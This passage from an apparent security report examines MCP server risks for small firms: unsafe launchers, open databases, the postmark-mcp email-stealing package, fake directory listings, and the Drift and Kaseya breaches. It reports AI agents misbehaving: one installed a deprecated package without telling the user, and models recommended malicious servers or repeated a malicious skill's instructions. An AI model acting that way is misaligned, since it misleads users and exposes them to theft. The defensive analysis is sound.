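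But the Flowise case also supports Anthropic's point about filters. One of OX's proposals was to include a list of permitted programs in the official kits, and a simple list of names would fail in the same way. llmist's *MCP Security*, documentation for a small library for building agents, describes a default of this kind. The library refuses to start a program unless its name is on a list of eight or the developer has marked it as trusted, and it rejects commands that contain spaces or certain special characters. These checks would stop some careless mistakes, but the list includes Python, which will run any script it receives.

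OX also suggested a switch that developers would have to set before the kit would run arbitrary commands. The switch would be easy to add, and having to type the word "unsafe" might make a developer stop and think. However, OX's own example sets the switch for an ordinary, harmless server. If every local server needs it, developers will copy the line from a tutorial without reading it.

Its most ambitious proposal was for hosts to start only servers that came with a manifest, a published description of what to run. Bucknall and colleagues point out that this would have stopped every existing local server from launching until its developer published one. Most of those servers run in hosts whose settings outsiders cannot change, so their developers would have had to do extra work because of a danger they did not create. Publishing a manifest could easily take each developer more time than a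 separate fix, in which case the central change would save no work.

Cantina recommends a better design, a catalogue from which users choose an approved server by name while the product fills in the whole command. OX's suggestion that developers configure the allowed commands in advance is similar. The catalogue avoids the weakness in Flowise's filter because the user supplies neither the program nor its arguments. A host can build one today, but the maintainers could also add one to the official kits as the recommended method and keep free-form launching for developers who need it. Existing servers would still work. Anthropic is right that the kits must be able to run any program, but it has not shown that this must be the easiest option for developers.

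Microsoft also called an unsafe default in Power Apps "by design" before reversing its position. Its decision was easier because few customers wanted public lists, whereas every local MCP server needs a launcher.

### The trust model and the consent rule

The maintainers have since clarified in the project's security policy that they assume a host's settings are trustworthy and make the host's developer responsible for keeping them so. Model Context Protocol's summary of the policy adds that the kits do not protect a host from a malicious local server, which can run any code once the host has started it. The stdio connection "is not a sandbox", and anyone who wants to run a server with reduced privileges has to enforce the limits separately. Cantina quotes a blunter description, "STDIO = arbitrary local binary execution", from the maintainers' meeting notes of 31 March 2026.

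A reseller who reads this will know not to rely on the kit to isolate the volunteer's program.

The maintainers do require hosts that can install a local server from a one-click link to warn users first, because an attacker can hide a harmful command behind such a link. In July 2025, well before OX published its findings, Delimarsky (2025) proposed this rule in *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation*, and the maintainers adopted it. The host must show the complete command, identify it as potentially dangerous, and wait for the user to approve or cancel. The maintainers also recommend, but do not require, that the host run the server in a sandbox with few privileges.

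The one-click rule helps a reseller who knows what a normal command looks like. An adviser who clicks a link will see a line of code and a warning, and may approve the command because she wants the tool. The optional sandbox would do more for the firm than the compulsory warning, because it would protect her even after she approved the command. The rule also does not cover a web form like LangFlow's or a settings file that an agent edits by itself.

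### The NSA's findings

The NSA published its information sheet in May 2026, a month after OX's report and two months before the latest version of MCP. The agency found that adoption of the protocol had outpaced its security model, and that security was "highly dependent on implementation discipline rather than protocol guarantees". It observed that some products let attackers' input reach places where it could run as code, and it called for both careful implementation and clearer specifications. It did not take a side on who should change the launcher.

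Many of the NSA's findings concern the duties in the running example. Many servers have no login, and those that do often don't distinguish between reading a record and deleting it. A server that a user has already approved can often gain new abilities without asking again. Many developers keep few logs or none. The July version of the core specification requires login systems to replace refresh tokens (credentials used to obtain new access tokens) issued to applications that cannot keep a secret secure, but it only recommends that access tokens expire. The NSA's statement that the specification sets no requirements for the life of a token is therefore not quite true of that version.

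The NSA prefers local servers for private data, because the data is less likely to leak on its way to another company. That fits the advice firm's set-up, but running servers locally makes isolation more important. The agency also recommends a sandbox for each tool and a filter that allows outgoing connections only to approved addresses. It warns that many popular MCP servers are no longer actively maintained. A reseller can check this in a few minutes before installing one.

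Other recommendations assume a larger organisation. The NSA recommends a formal process for tracking newly discovered flaws, an inventory of every server and its version, and logs that feed into a central monitoring system. The reseller could fit a small office's inventory on one page and leave a copy with the firm, but somebody would still have to check it against new warnings.

The agency also advises organisations to scan their networks regularly for MCP servers that respond without a login, and it names four standalone tools for this. The reseller could run one before leaving, but a single scan would miss a server that someone installs or exposes later.

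## Two databases left open through MCP servers, 2026

A stranger can find an MCP server that requires no login as easily as its owner can. In the spring of 2026, UpGuard, the security company that reported the open Power Apps lists in 2021, found two such servers, each connected to a large share of a company's data. UpGuard did not report who built them, so an employee, a reseller or a larger contractor could have built either one. It also did not report whether criminals took any data before it found the servers.

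### A private equity firm in March

On Friday 20 March 2026, UpGuard found a server that let anyone read 8,385 tables in a private equity firm's Snowflake account. *Shared Context* (Pollock, 2026) does not name the firm but says it has about 200 staff and manages $4 billion. UpGuard notified the firm the same day. The data was still open on Monday 23 March, so UpGuard emailed two employees individually, and the data became inaccessible later that day. The firm never replied or disclosed the exposure publicly.

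The tables held 21,620 current contacts, the terms of deals under negotiation, and employees' emails and attachments. They also held administrator credentials for other services, including AWS, Azure, Cloudflare and Dropbox. Closing the server did not cancel those credentials, and Pollock does not say whether the firm cancelled them.

### Square Yards in May

On 28 May, UpGuard found an open server at Square Yards, a large Indian property company. The server ran DBHub, a free program from the software company Bytebase that lets agents query databases. UpGuard notified Square Yards the next day. The company secured the data soon afterwards but, like the private equity firm, never replied.

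This server gave access to 2,178 tables totalling over 650 GB. One table of contacts had more than 15.6 million rows, and others held passport numbers, tax numbers and national identity numbers. In *Open House*, Pollock (2026) calls this the largest exposure of sensitive personal data yet attributed to an MCP server without a login. The main employee table stored bank account numbers only in scrambled form, but another table of about the same size held employees' account numbers in plain text.

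### How a private database becomes public

Suppose the reseller in the running example moves the volunteer's MCP server to a rented cloud machine so that the advisers can use their agent from home. The client database still requires a password and still refuses connections from unknown addresses, but the MCP server has the password and a permitted address. If the server doesn't require a login, which the protocol makes optional, a stranger can connect, list its tools and send a query. The server passes the query to the database with its own credentials, and the database returns the clients' records as it would for an adviser.

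The Capital One thief also used a trusted program to reach data she could not reach directly, but she had to exploit a faulty firewall first. A stranger can reach these two databases just by using the MCP servers as designed.

In such a theft, the stranger sends requests straight to the server without going through an AI model. Training the model to resist hostile emails therefore doesn't prevent the theft, and neither do the host's requests for approval. A second login factor on the Snowflake account would not have helped, because the server had already logged in. Narrower permissions would have reduced the loss, since an agent that answers questions about deals does not need to read the administrator's keys.

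### UpGuard's two explanations

Pollock explains the two exposures differently. In the first report, he writes that MCP servers "allow users to make anything insecure". A company can teach its staff to use a cloud storage folder's privacy setting, but an MCP server can connect to almost any system and bypass that system's settings. In the second report, he calls the Square Yards exposure a configuration error, "not a vulnerability in MCP or DBHub specifically", and puts it in the same category as the open storage folders of earlier years.

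Both explanations can be true, because the first concerns how much an MCP server can expose and the second concerns the mistake that exposes it. But they suggest different remedies. AWS could make new storage folders private because it controlled the setting, whereas Snowflake cannot add a login to an MCP server that somebody else wrote. If the error is in the configuration, the fix should come from the people who installed and wrote the MCP server.

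DBHub's documentation suggests that Pollock was too generous to the program's author, because DBHub had no login to turn on. In 2025 a user, 0x5un5h1n3, asked Bytebase to add one in *Add Bearer token authentication for HTTP transport security*, warning, "Anyone with the server URL can access the database". In July 2026 the project's front page, Bytebase's *DBHub*, still stated that the program "does not authenticate HTTP clients". Pollock recommends requiring a token from every caller, but anyone running DBHub over a network needed a second program in front of it to check the token.

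The network setting was no safer. By default, DBHub runs in local mode and starts no network server, according to Glama's *Server Options*, a copy of the manual from December 2025. But if the installer chose network mode, DBHub listened on all of the machine's network connections. In April, a contributor, Isla-Liu (2026), pointed out that this behavior was hard-coded, so operators could not restrict it from within DBHub. Isla-Liu wrote an option to accept connections only from the same machine, but kept the old default so that existing installations would keep working. Bytebase accepted the option and added a warning to the manual. On 25 May, three days before UpGuard found the Square Yards server, Bytebase's front page still offered network mode in its quick-start commands without mentioning login.

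Someone at Square Yards, or working for it, still had to choose network mode and let outside traffic reach the machine. There can be good reasons to choose network mode, such as using the agent-building product Dify, which cannot use DBHub in local mode, according to Bytebase's installation guide. But other projects had safer defaults. Even in network mode, the database MCP servers from Apache ShardingSphere and Apache SkyWalking accept connections only from the same machine unless the installer changes the setting. SkyWalking's server also has a setting for a token.

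Other researchers do treat a missing login as a vulnerability. Akamai, for example, lists missing authentication among the vulnerabilities it found in three popular database MCP servers. The label matters because a vulnerability usually gets an entry in public databases that security teams check, whereas a configuration error may get only a warning in the manual. UpGuard itself wanted Microsoft to treat the Power Apps mistake like a vulnerability, and the same argument applies to DBHub.

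By July, Bytebase also offered a one-click version of DBHub for non-technical users. It runs only on the user's computer and cannot change the database. This would suit the advice firm much better than a network server, as long as the advisers worked at the computers where the reseller had installed it.

### What the scans counted

Reports of "open" MCP servers mix several findings. A server may only answer a handshake, the exchange that starts a connection, or it may also list its tools for a caller who has not logged in. The serious case is a server that runs a tool for that caller and returns private data. Researchers seldom test for this because running a tool on a stranger's system could change something, and the owner may object, as Indiana did after UpGuard's Power Apps discovery.

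The methods vary too. *Exposing the Unseen* (Goldberg) describes the first scan, in which the security company Knostic used the search engine Shodan and checked a sample by hand. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* used the company's own internet-wide scanner, which queried each server for what it offered but never ran a tool. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) took 28,715 candidates from two search engines and sent each a handshake. *Exposed by Design* (2026) combines eleven sources with active tests for flaws.

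| Scan | Date | Servers that answered | Access without a login | Sensitive data returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldberg | 2025 | 1,862 | All 119 in the sample listed their tools | No figure |
| Censys | April 2026 | 12,520 | 11,379 listed at least one tool | Not tested |
| Zhou and colleagues | Published May 2026 | 7,973 | 3,233 exposed their tools | One case in a sample of unstated size |
| *Exposed by Design* | July 2026 | 640 | About 380 of 414 tested had no OAuth | No figure |

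Two other counts fall within this range. The security company Bitsight found roughly 1,000 servers without authorization in December 2025, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). GuidePoint Security's *When MCP Deployment Security Makes You Say AI, AI, AI* gives a preliminary figure of over 2,000.

The totals are hard to compare. About 91% of the servers Censys found listed tools, against 41% of those Zhou and colleagues found, largely because Censys counted only servers it could reach without a login. Servers without OAuth may also have other protection. Zhou and colleagues found that 29% of their servers used a fixed token or key instead, so the *Exposed by Design* figure of 380 servers may include some that were not open to everyone. Censys's total passed 21,000 by 6 May, but its scanner had been running for less than two weeks and was still finding servers that were already online when it started.

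Many servers are open on purpose, or hold nothing worth stealing. Censys found dozens that report the weather and hundreds that collect news. It also found one that seemed to expose a company's production keys, but was probably a decoy. Zhou and colleagues looked at a random selection of servers without a login, and most were tests or demonstrations. The exception was a customer database that its owner had meant for internal use. Anyone could query more than 5,000 records containing names, phone numbers and home or business addresses. Zhou and colleagues reported it and obtained an official vulnerability number.

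Nobody knows how many servers leak private data. The number could also change quickly, because 41.6% of the servers studied in *Exposed by Design* disappeared within three days. The paper attributes this to rapid deployment without security review, though people shutting down test servers would produce the same result. Either way, a monthly scan would miss many short-lived servers.

### Why a small customer would not notice

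The private equity firm had custom AI tools, and Square Yards had a large technical operation. Pollock argues that smaller professional firms are less able to protect themselves, even though they hold confidential data and move large sums of money. Pollock thinks such firms are lucky to have even one general IT worker. The 418,181 law firms in the United States average 3.3 employees. Three-quarters of the country's 19,000 architecture firms have fewer than ten employees, and 155,000 medical practices have 50 or fewer. The average financial advisory firm serving individuals has nine employees, like the firm in the running example, and manages $365 million, about $40 million per employee.

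These figures measure the size of firms, and nobody has measured how often they detect an open server. But a missing login could go unnoticed for years, because the agent answers the same questions at the same speed whether or not strangers can also query the database. To find the fault, someone would have to try connecting from outside the office or read the server's logs, and the advisers hired a reseller because they don't do that kind of work.

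They might not act on an outsider's warning either, because an unexpected email from an unknown company about exposed client data looks much like a scam. UpGuard's first message to the private equity firm had no visible effect over a weekend, even though the firm had about 200 people who might have read it.

### Who could have warned them

Pollock points out that the fault is visible from outside before anyone takes data. UpGuard sells this kind of monitoring, but anyone who looks can see the fault, including criminals. SANS ISC, which tracks attacks on the internet, found that 49 addresses had sent valid MCP handshakes to a single web host. Adversa AI's *Top MCP security resources* (2026) dates the finding to 13 July and says it came from fourteen days of logs. Some of those visitors may have been researchers.

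Commercial scanners could already detect the problem. Tenable's *MCP Server Unauthenticated Access* (2025) describes a check, released in June 2025, that reports any MCP server without a login but rates the finding "Info" and advises the user to confirm that the access is expected. That rating is too low for a server that exposes a company's payroll, though it is reasonable for one that provides weather data. The advice firm would also need to own the scanner, run it and read the results.

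Hosting companies could reach more customers. In Censys's April scan, seven of them hosted about 41% of the servers, and AWS alone hosted 22%. Each has an email address for every account holder, and AWS began scanning for open firewalls after the Capital One theft. A hosting company cannot be certain that an open server is a mistake, but the names of the server's tools are good evidence. DBHub's main tool is called "execute_sql", and few businesses want strangers to query their databases. The hosting company could read that name without running a query.

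Censys counted 52 servers under the name DBHub in April, a month before UpGuard found the one at Square Yards, so warning DBHub's users would have taken little work. It is unknown whether the Square Yards server was among the 52, or which company hosted either of the exposed servers.

Non-profits could also scan for exposed MCP servers. Shadowserver looks for exposed and misconfigured services and reports what it finds. Its *News & Insights* records more than 3.6 million reachable MySQL servers in May 2022, so the number of MCP servers would be manageable. If a report goes to the hosting company, the company still has to forward it, possibly to a reseller who finished the job a year ago.

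Before leaving, the reseller could have checked for free whether the server was open to the internet, using a laptop on a mobile phone's connection and any program that supports MCP. If the server lists its tools over that connection without requiring a login, anyone else on the internet can list them too.

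## The postmark-mcp package and the vetting of tool directories

A reseller can test whether strangers can reach an MCP server, but will find it harder to tell whether the server's author is stealing from its users. In September 2025, someone published a package called postmark-mcp on npm, the main site where JavaScript programmers download code. The package let agents send email through Postmark, a service businesses use to deliver messages such as invoices and password resets. From version 1.0.16, it also sent hidden copies of those emails to the publisher.

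Koi, the security company that reported the theft, called the package the first malicious MCP server seen in real use. Postmark had put the code for its own MCP server on GitHub, and the thief uploaded a copy to npm under the same name. Postmark said it had nothing to do with the package and had never published its server on npm. None of the reports names an organisation that installed the package, so it is unknown whether resellers installed it for customers.

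### Two days of normal behaviour

Koi emphasises that the package worked properly for 15 versions before the theft began, and warns that a tool can be harmless for months and then turn malicious. This package was harmless for about two days. Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* dates the first version to 15 September and version 1.0.18 to 17 September. The publisher deleted the package by 25 September, after Koi contacted him, but copies that people had already installed kept running.

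The theft took one added line of code, which put the publisher's address in the blind-copy field. Koi says the package copied every email, but in the code Snyk reproduces, the line appears in the ordinary sending tool and not in a second tool that sends from templates.

Approving each email would not have helped. If the advice firm in the running example had used this package, the host would have shown the adviser the recipient, subject and text the model had supplied. The server added the extra address afterwards and reported success, naming only the intended recipient, so neither the adviser nor the model could have seen that the email had another recipient.

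### The estimate of 300 organisations

Koi estimated that 3,000 to 15,000 emails were stolen each day. It assumed that "maybe 20%" of the 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use and counted each of those as one organisation, which gives 300. It then assumed that each organisation sent 10 to 50 emails a day.

Only the number of downloads in Koi's estimate was measured. The Hacker News (2025) gives the total as 1,643, so Koi's figure for "every single week" really covers the package's whole life of about ten days. Koi's method would give 75 organisations if 5% of the weekly downloads were in use, and 750 if half were. One user may also have downloaded several of the versions that appeared in those two days. Koi was open about guessing, but it sells a product that blocks such packages, so it benefits from a high estimate.

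### What a careful reseller could have noticed

The publisher's identity was the best clue. The npm account was "phanpak", but the code listed Jabal Torres as its author. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails* identifies Torres as a Postmark employee who created the genuine project. A reseller could have looked for the npm package in Postmark's documentation, found no mention of it, and decided not to install it. This check takes a few minutes and would have worked from the package's first version.

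What the reseller checks matters, though. According to Koi, the publisher seemed to be a software engineer in Paris who used his real name and had many legitimate projects. That would have reassured anyone checking only that he was a real person. Checking whether a publisher represents the vendor also does little for the volunteer's database program, because the volunteer never claimed to represent the database vendor.

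Watching outgoing traffic would have been of limited use, because the server sent one ordinary request to Postmark, and Postmark's own machines delivered the hidden copy. A filter that allowed connections only to Postmark would not have stopped the theft. Snyk's advice to block the thief's domain has the same weakness, since the customer's computer never needed to contact it. A reseller could have found the extra address by sending a test message and checking Postmark's log of sent mail.

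Pinning the package to version 1.0.15 would have protected someone who had installed that version, as long as nobody updated it. But most packages depend on dozens of others, which can change even when the main package does not. Zorz (2026), in *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think*, describes a test by James Lagermann of the security company Corelight. One MCP server, pinned to a single version, ran with 15 different sets of dependencies in five weeks, and 23 of its 69 packages changed. The program that started the server ignored the project's list of exact dependencies and downloaded new ones whenever it rebuilt the installation.

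Corelight then froze five servers and all their dependencies. It started them 457 times over two weeks, and nothing changed. But frozen software also misses fixes. On the day Corelight froze one server, 40 of its packages were already older than the versions it would otherwise have downloaded, and some of those packages affected security.

### Twenty customers with ten tools each

Somebody therefore has to review the updates. Suppose a two-person reseller has twenty customers with ten tools each, or 200 installations. Assume a first review takes two hours, each tool is updated once a month, reading the changes takes half an hour, and installing them takes five minutes per customer. These figures are invented, and real tools vary widely.

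| Hours in the first year | All customers use the same ten tools | All 200 tools are different |
|---|---|---|
| First review | 20 | 400 |
| Reading monthly updates | 60 | 1,200 |
| Installing the updates | 200 | 200 |
| **Total** | **280** | **1,800** |

A reseller that offers everyone the same ten tools needs 14 hours a year for each customer, nearly as long as the original two-day job. With 200 different tools, the work would occupy one of the two people full time. A small reseller that wants to do this work properly has to limit its customers' choice of tools and charge a recurring fee.

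The table leaves out dependencies. At the rate Corelight observed, each tool would have about 240 changed packages a year. Spending 15 minutes on each change would add 600 hours a year for ten tools. The total would be lower where tools share packages, but few small resellers could do even half of this work.

The first review, which takes 20 hours for ten shared tools, is not enough on its own. A reseller who read every line of postmark-mcp version 1.0.15 would have found no code that stole emails, because the publisher had not yet added it. If the customer's computer fetched the newest version each time the agent started, the theft could have begun the day after the review.

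Waiting two weeks before installing any new release is a precaution that takes less work. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), the public record that identifies the package as malicious, appeared on 26 September, nine days after version 1.0.16. A reseller who waited two weeks would never have installed postmark-mcp. But urgent security fixes would also arrive two weeks late, and waiting only works if someone else installs the new version sooner and examines it.

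### What the directories check

OX Security's *The MCP Supply Chain Risk* suggests that a reseller who can't afford this work can't rely on a directory to have done it. OX submitted a mock malicious server to eleven MCP directories, and nine accepted it without review. Only GitHub's managed registry blocked it, and OX does not explain what happened at the eleventh. The test did not measure how quickly the nine directories would have removed a malicious server after a complaint.

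The protocol's maintainers run the official MCP Registry, which holds descriptions of servers and links to their code. Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry* explains that publishers must prove they control the GitHub account or internet domain in a server's name. Someone impersonating Postmark could list a server under their own domain but not under Postmark's, so the check helps people who read the full name and know what it should be.

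The Registry does not scan code. Its maintainers leave that to package sites, such as npm, and to the directories that copy its listings. One maintainer, quoted by Socket, said the project had put off source-code scanning until a later stage. Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy* promises to remove malware but not servers with security vulnerabilities, and tells users to "assume minimal-to-no moderation". The checks at npm did not stop postmark-mcp, and most of the directories OX tested did not check at all, so a server can pass through the Registry, a package site and a directory without anyone reading its code.

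OSV's *CVE-2026-45781* describes a flaw in the Registry's ownership check that let a publisher claim someone else's container image (a packaged program). If the site hosting the image was too busy to answer the Registry's query, the Registry accepted the claim instead of trying again later. The maintainers have fixed the flaw, which OSV rates as low severity.

### Lookalike servers

Other criminals have spread fake agent tools on a much larger scale. Island's *AgentBaiting* (2026) traces about 7,600 malicious GitHub projects to one operation, which had targeted software developers for years before it turned to agent tools. More than 800 of the projects posed as MCP servers or skills, in a wave that peaked in April 2026. Island, which sells a secure web browser, found over 600 listings for these fake tools in public directories, including LobeHub, Glama, MCP.so and MCP Market. It could not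 tell whether the criminals had submitted the listings or the directories had copied them automatically. The 14 million downloads Island reports are for the whole operation, not just the fake agent tools.

One project supposedly offered 263 tools for the data platform Databricks. Its instructions were to download a ZIP file and run the program inside. The download contained no MCP server, and the program installed malware that steals saved passwords and active logins. A reseller could have become suspicious without reading any code, because an MCP server doesn't normally arrive as a Windows program in a ZIP file. Some of the accounts were harder to spot, such as one whose name differed from a real developer's by a single character.

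Asking an AI model for a recommendation did not reliably protect users from malicious tools. When Island asked for a free Walmart MCP server, Gemini and ChatGPT both recommended a malicious one. In another test, Claude Code found a malicious skill and, in one run, repeated its installation instructions as an alternative to a safe skill. In other runs, it detected the suspicious files and refused.

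UpGuard describes a more sophisticated lookalike, a copy of an MCP server for the Oura Ring health tracker that worked exactly like the original while it stole passwords. Its makers spent three months building up five fake developer accounts before they submitted it to a directory in February 2026. In a more recent case, fake servers for two cryptocurrency exchanges ran malware as soon as the host started them, before the agent had called any tool. ThreatRoundup's *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Rob You* (2026) reports that digital wallets linked to the operation had received about $49,900 since February. These reports do not say who installed the fake servers or whether any victims had hired a reseller.

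An OECD database entry on lookalike servers is weaker evidence because its AI-generated summary and classification contradict each other. The summary describes an attack observed over four months, but the entry is classified as a case in which no incident has occurred.

### Honest servers with flaws

Most published servers are probably not malicious, but many have flaws. Straiker, a security company, tracks 17,651 MCP servers and counts 4,242 (24%) with at least one known vulnerability. It also classes 28.6% of the tools it has catalogued as dangerous, but this figure reflects what tools can do more than how well they were written. Over half of the "dangerous" tools give access to databases or files, and the advice firm's agent needs such a tool to do its job.

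Corelight's study is much smaller, but a reseller can act on its findings. Lagermann took 35 servers from two vendors' catalogues and his company's lab, and checked how their authors recommended installing them. For 23 of the 35, the recommended method would fetch dependencies from a public site at every launch, installation or rebuild. The sample was not random, so the proportion among all MCP servers may be quite different. Still, vendors had chosen to list some of these servers. After Lagermann notified the people responsible, one company changed how it reviews submissions and another began repackaging its server.

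Remote servers raise a different problem, because the code runs on someone else's machine and a reseller cannot stop it from changing. The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026) reports that OX examined 15,465 servers listed in public directories and found no sign of vetting. Some of the listings pointed to expired domains. Anyone who buys one of these domains can put a new server at the old address, and the directory will send users to it.

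### Should review be compulsory?

Central review would save resellers from each having to read the same update. GitHub's registry blocked OX's submission, so at least some screening is practical. Docker goes further in its catalogue of MCP servers. It ties each listing to one exact version of the source code, checks for new versions every night, and records each proposed update so that others can inspect it. This process can catch a change like the one in version 1.0.16, provided that someone reads the proposed updates.

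If each server had one update a month and each update took half an hour to read, a directory with 15,465 servers would need about 93,000 hours of review a year, or more than fifty full-time reviewers. With fewer reviewers, updates would be delayed, including those that fix security flaws. Volunteer developers might also stop publishing through a directory that delayed every release.

Compulsory review would also give a few companies control over which tools people can use. GitHub belongs to Microsoft, which sells its own agents and would have to review its competitors' tools. The MCP Registry's maintainers deliberately keep their list open and leave selection to other directories. This makes it easier for newcomers to publish but leaves small customers with no obvious list to trust.

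Automated scanners cost less than human reviewers, but they can give false assurance. Constantin (2026), in *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*, reports that the security firm AIR made a harmless fake skill and got it past scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA. AIR says the skill reached 26,000 agents. The scanners were arguably right to pass it, since it was harmless. But a publisher can add harmful code later, and TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* describes attackers who did this with copied skills. A permanent "reviewed" badge on postmark-mcp would have made the thief behind it seem more trustworthy.

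Reviewing every server by hand is therefore probably not worth the cost, but directories could reasonably check that a server carrying a company's name comes from that company, list exact versions, and have a person read any update to a tool that sends messages or handles passwords. For the advice firm, this human review would cover the mailbox tool, where a single added line could do the most harm.

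Hosts would have to enforce these checks, because a reseller can always install an unlisted server, and a warning is not enough. *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (Zorz, 2026) reports a case in which an agent looked up a package, received the message "This package is deprecated", and installed it anyway without telling the user. Nadav Claude Cohen, the researcher who described the case, suggests that harnesses should refuse deprecated servers, including ones already installed, but notes that this works only if every harness does it.

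Hosts could refuse known malware in the same way. From 26 September 2025, a host that checked OSV's records before starting a server could have blocked postmark-mcp on every customer's computer, even if the reseller had left months before. The block would still have come nine days after the first emails were stolen.

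## Salesloft Drift and Kaseya: suppliers that hold access to many customers

Blocking malicious packages does not help when someone steals an honest supplier's credentials. A supplier that connects to many customers' accounts often stores a token for each one, and a thief who breaks in once can take them all. This happened in 2025 to Salesloft, which sells software for sales teams, including Drift, an AI chatbot for company websites.

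The thief used Drift's tokens to copy customers' records from Salesforce, an online service where companies keep sales contacts and support requests. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of over 700 "potentially impacted" organisations. Some of them may have lost nothing, as with the 165 organisations in the Snowflake case. Salesloft supplied the connection and customers authorised it, but it is unknown how many had hired someone to set it up.

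### Twenty weeks before the thefts

Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the company's security page, carries the findings of Mandiant, which investigated the break-in. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, describe what Google observed. Together they give this sequence:

- From March to June 2025, the attacker used Salesloft's GitHub account to download code, add a guest user and set up automated workflows. Mandiant dates the first activity to 22 March.
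- The attacker then entered Drift's AWS environment and took the tokens for customers' connections.
- From 8 to 18 August, the attacker exported large amounts of data from customers' Salesforce accounts. On 9 August, the attacker also read a few Google mailboxes connected to Drift.
- On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all of Drift's Salesforce tokens.
- On 28 August, Google cancelled the tokens for connected mailboxes and advised customers to treat every token stored in Drift as potentially stolen.
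- On 5 September, Salesloft took Drift offline. It returned on 16 September.

Nearly twenty weeks therefore passed between the attacker's first activity and the first known export. Salesloft had the best chance of noticing the intrusion during that time, because the attacker was in its systems and had not yet touched the customers' records.

### Why a second factor did not help

When a customer connected Drift to Salesforce, an administrator logged in and approved the connection. Salesforce then gave Drift an access token and a refresh token for renewing it. Drift could then use the tokens without anyone logging in, which let the chatbot work at any hour. Anyone who stole copies of the tokens could do the same. During the Snowflake thefts, Salesloft had reassured customers that its own Snowflake accounts required a second factor, but requiring a second factor at login doesn't stop a thief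 from using a token issued afterward.

The tokens let the thief query customers' accounts, users, sales opportunities and support cases. The thief searched the stolen data for AWS keys, passwords and Snowflake tokens, and Google's investigators concluded that finding such credentials was the main aim. People sometimes paste passwords into support requests, so a customer who cancelled Drift's access could still be at risk from a password shared months earlier.

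Narrower permissions would have reduced the damage. The thief could reach only the Google mailboxes that customers had connected to Drift, not others in the same company. A website chatbot probably needs to look up and add contacts, but not to export every old support case.

The thief's requests also looked unusual. Salesloft says all genuine Drift traffic came from a published set of internet addresses, whereas the thief used rented cloud machines and Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from. One of the thief's programs sent the name "Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher/1.0" with its requests. A customer that accepted Drift's tokens only from Drift's addresses could have blocked the thief's requests. Salesforce received the requests for every customer, so it was better placed than any one customer to spot the pattern. Google found no vulnerability in Salesforce's core platform, but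 as with Snowflake, that does not show whether the platform's default settings were strict enough.

### One cancellation or hundreds

Salesloft's first notice, on 20 August, asked administrators to reconnect Drift to Salesforce but did not mention the stolen tokens (Krebs on Security, 2025). An administrator who followed the instructions would have got the chatbot working again without knowing to check for stolen data. Google and Salesloft described the theft publicly six days later.

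Large customers ran their own investigations. Workday, which makes personnel and finance software, learned of the problem on 23 August. It disconnected Drift, cancelled the tokens, hired forensic investigators and checked which of its own suppliers used Drift. Elastic, a software company, received no notice that it was affected, but it investigated anyway and found that the thief could have read one of its mailboxes. The nine-person advice firm in the running example could not have done much of this and would have needed someone to tell it what to cancel.

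Salesforce took two steps that customers could not. It removed Drift from AppExchange, its directory of add-ons, and later switched off the connections to all of Salesloft's products, including those with no sign of a break-in. Sales teams could still use Salesloft, but their records stopped synchronising until the connection was restored on 7 September, according to SecurityWeek. This disrupted customers whose data was never at risk, but Salesforce could not have known at first which connections were safe.

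How quickly anyone could cancel access depended on the type of credential. For connections that used OAuth, Salesloft cancelled access for every affected customer by replacing its own central keys, which made the tokens useless. Each customer who had pasted an API key into Drift had to read the notice, log in to the outside service and cancel the key there. A reseller who copies an API key into a settings file leaves its customer with the same task.

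### Kaseya, 2021

Kaseya sells VSA, a program that IT service firms use to manage their customers' computers remotely. Each service firm runs its own VSA server or rents one from Kaseya, and its customers' computers carry out the commands the server sends. On 2 July 2021, criminals exploited flaws in VSA to spread ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that the criminals can demand payment.

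Kaseya's *Updates Regarding VSA Security Incident* (2021) reports that the attack affected fewer than 60 direct customers and fewer than 1,500 businesses that those customers served. About 35 of the roughly 50 direct victims known by then were managed service providers, or IT service firms, according to Gately (2021) in *Kaseya Ransomware Attack 'Going to Be Another SolarWinds'*. Their customers were mostly businesses with fewer than 30 employees, such as dentists, accountants and restaurants, according to a press release from Kaseya (2021).

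Only Kaseya could fix its software. Volunteer researchers at the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure (DIVD) had told the company about seven flaws on 6 April. *Kaseya VSA Limited Disclosure* (Breedijk, 2021) explains that DIVD did not warn the service firms, because the details might have leaked to criminals. Kaseya had fixed four of the flaws by 8 May, and Breedijk praises its response.

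The flaws that the criminals used included one of the remaining three. *DIVD-2021-00011* (Oudshoorn, 2021) records that Kaseya released the fix on its own hosted servers on 26 June. Service firms that ran their own servers were due to get it on 7 July, according to CRN's *Kaseya Was Warned In April Of Vulnerability Exploited By REvil Gang*. The attack came five days before that date, and Kaseya found no evidence that any customer on its hosted servers was a victim. This is a point in favour of central suppliers, which can repair their own machines without waiting for customers to act.

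The service firms had no patch to install, but they might have avoided the attack by keeping their servers off the open internet, since DIVD had found the exposed ones with a scan. CISA's *Kaseya Ransomware Attack*, guidance published afterward, advises customers to route all of a provider's traffic through a dedicated private connection.

Once the attack began, the quickest remedy was to switch the servers off. Kaseya shut down the servers it hosted within an hour of the first alert and contacted firms that ran their own by email, telephone and messages inside the product. The warning came too late for some of them. DIVD (2021) reports that it scanned for servers still running and alerted their network operators, and that almost all were offline by 9 July. Kaseya released the patch for firms' own servers on 11 July.

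The dentists and restaurants were the last to hear, because Kaseya sent its warnings to its own customers, the service firms, and did not promise them a statement to pass on until 6 July. Many of the small businesses had probably never heard of VSA, so their first sign of trouble may have been files that would not open. Businesses that escaped the ransomware still had a problem, because their providers had used VSA to install updates. CISA told these businesses to go back to installing updates by hand.

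The Kaseya attackers took over servers that already controlled the businesses' computers, so they did not need to steal a key for each business. A reseller that keeps remote-control software on its customers' machines creates the same risk, even if it stores none of their tokens.

### Twenty customers and one thief

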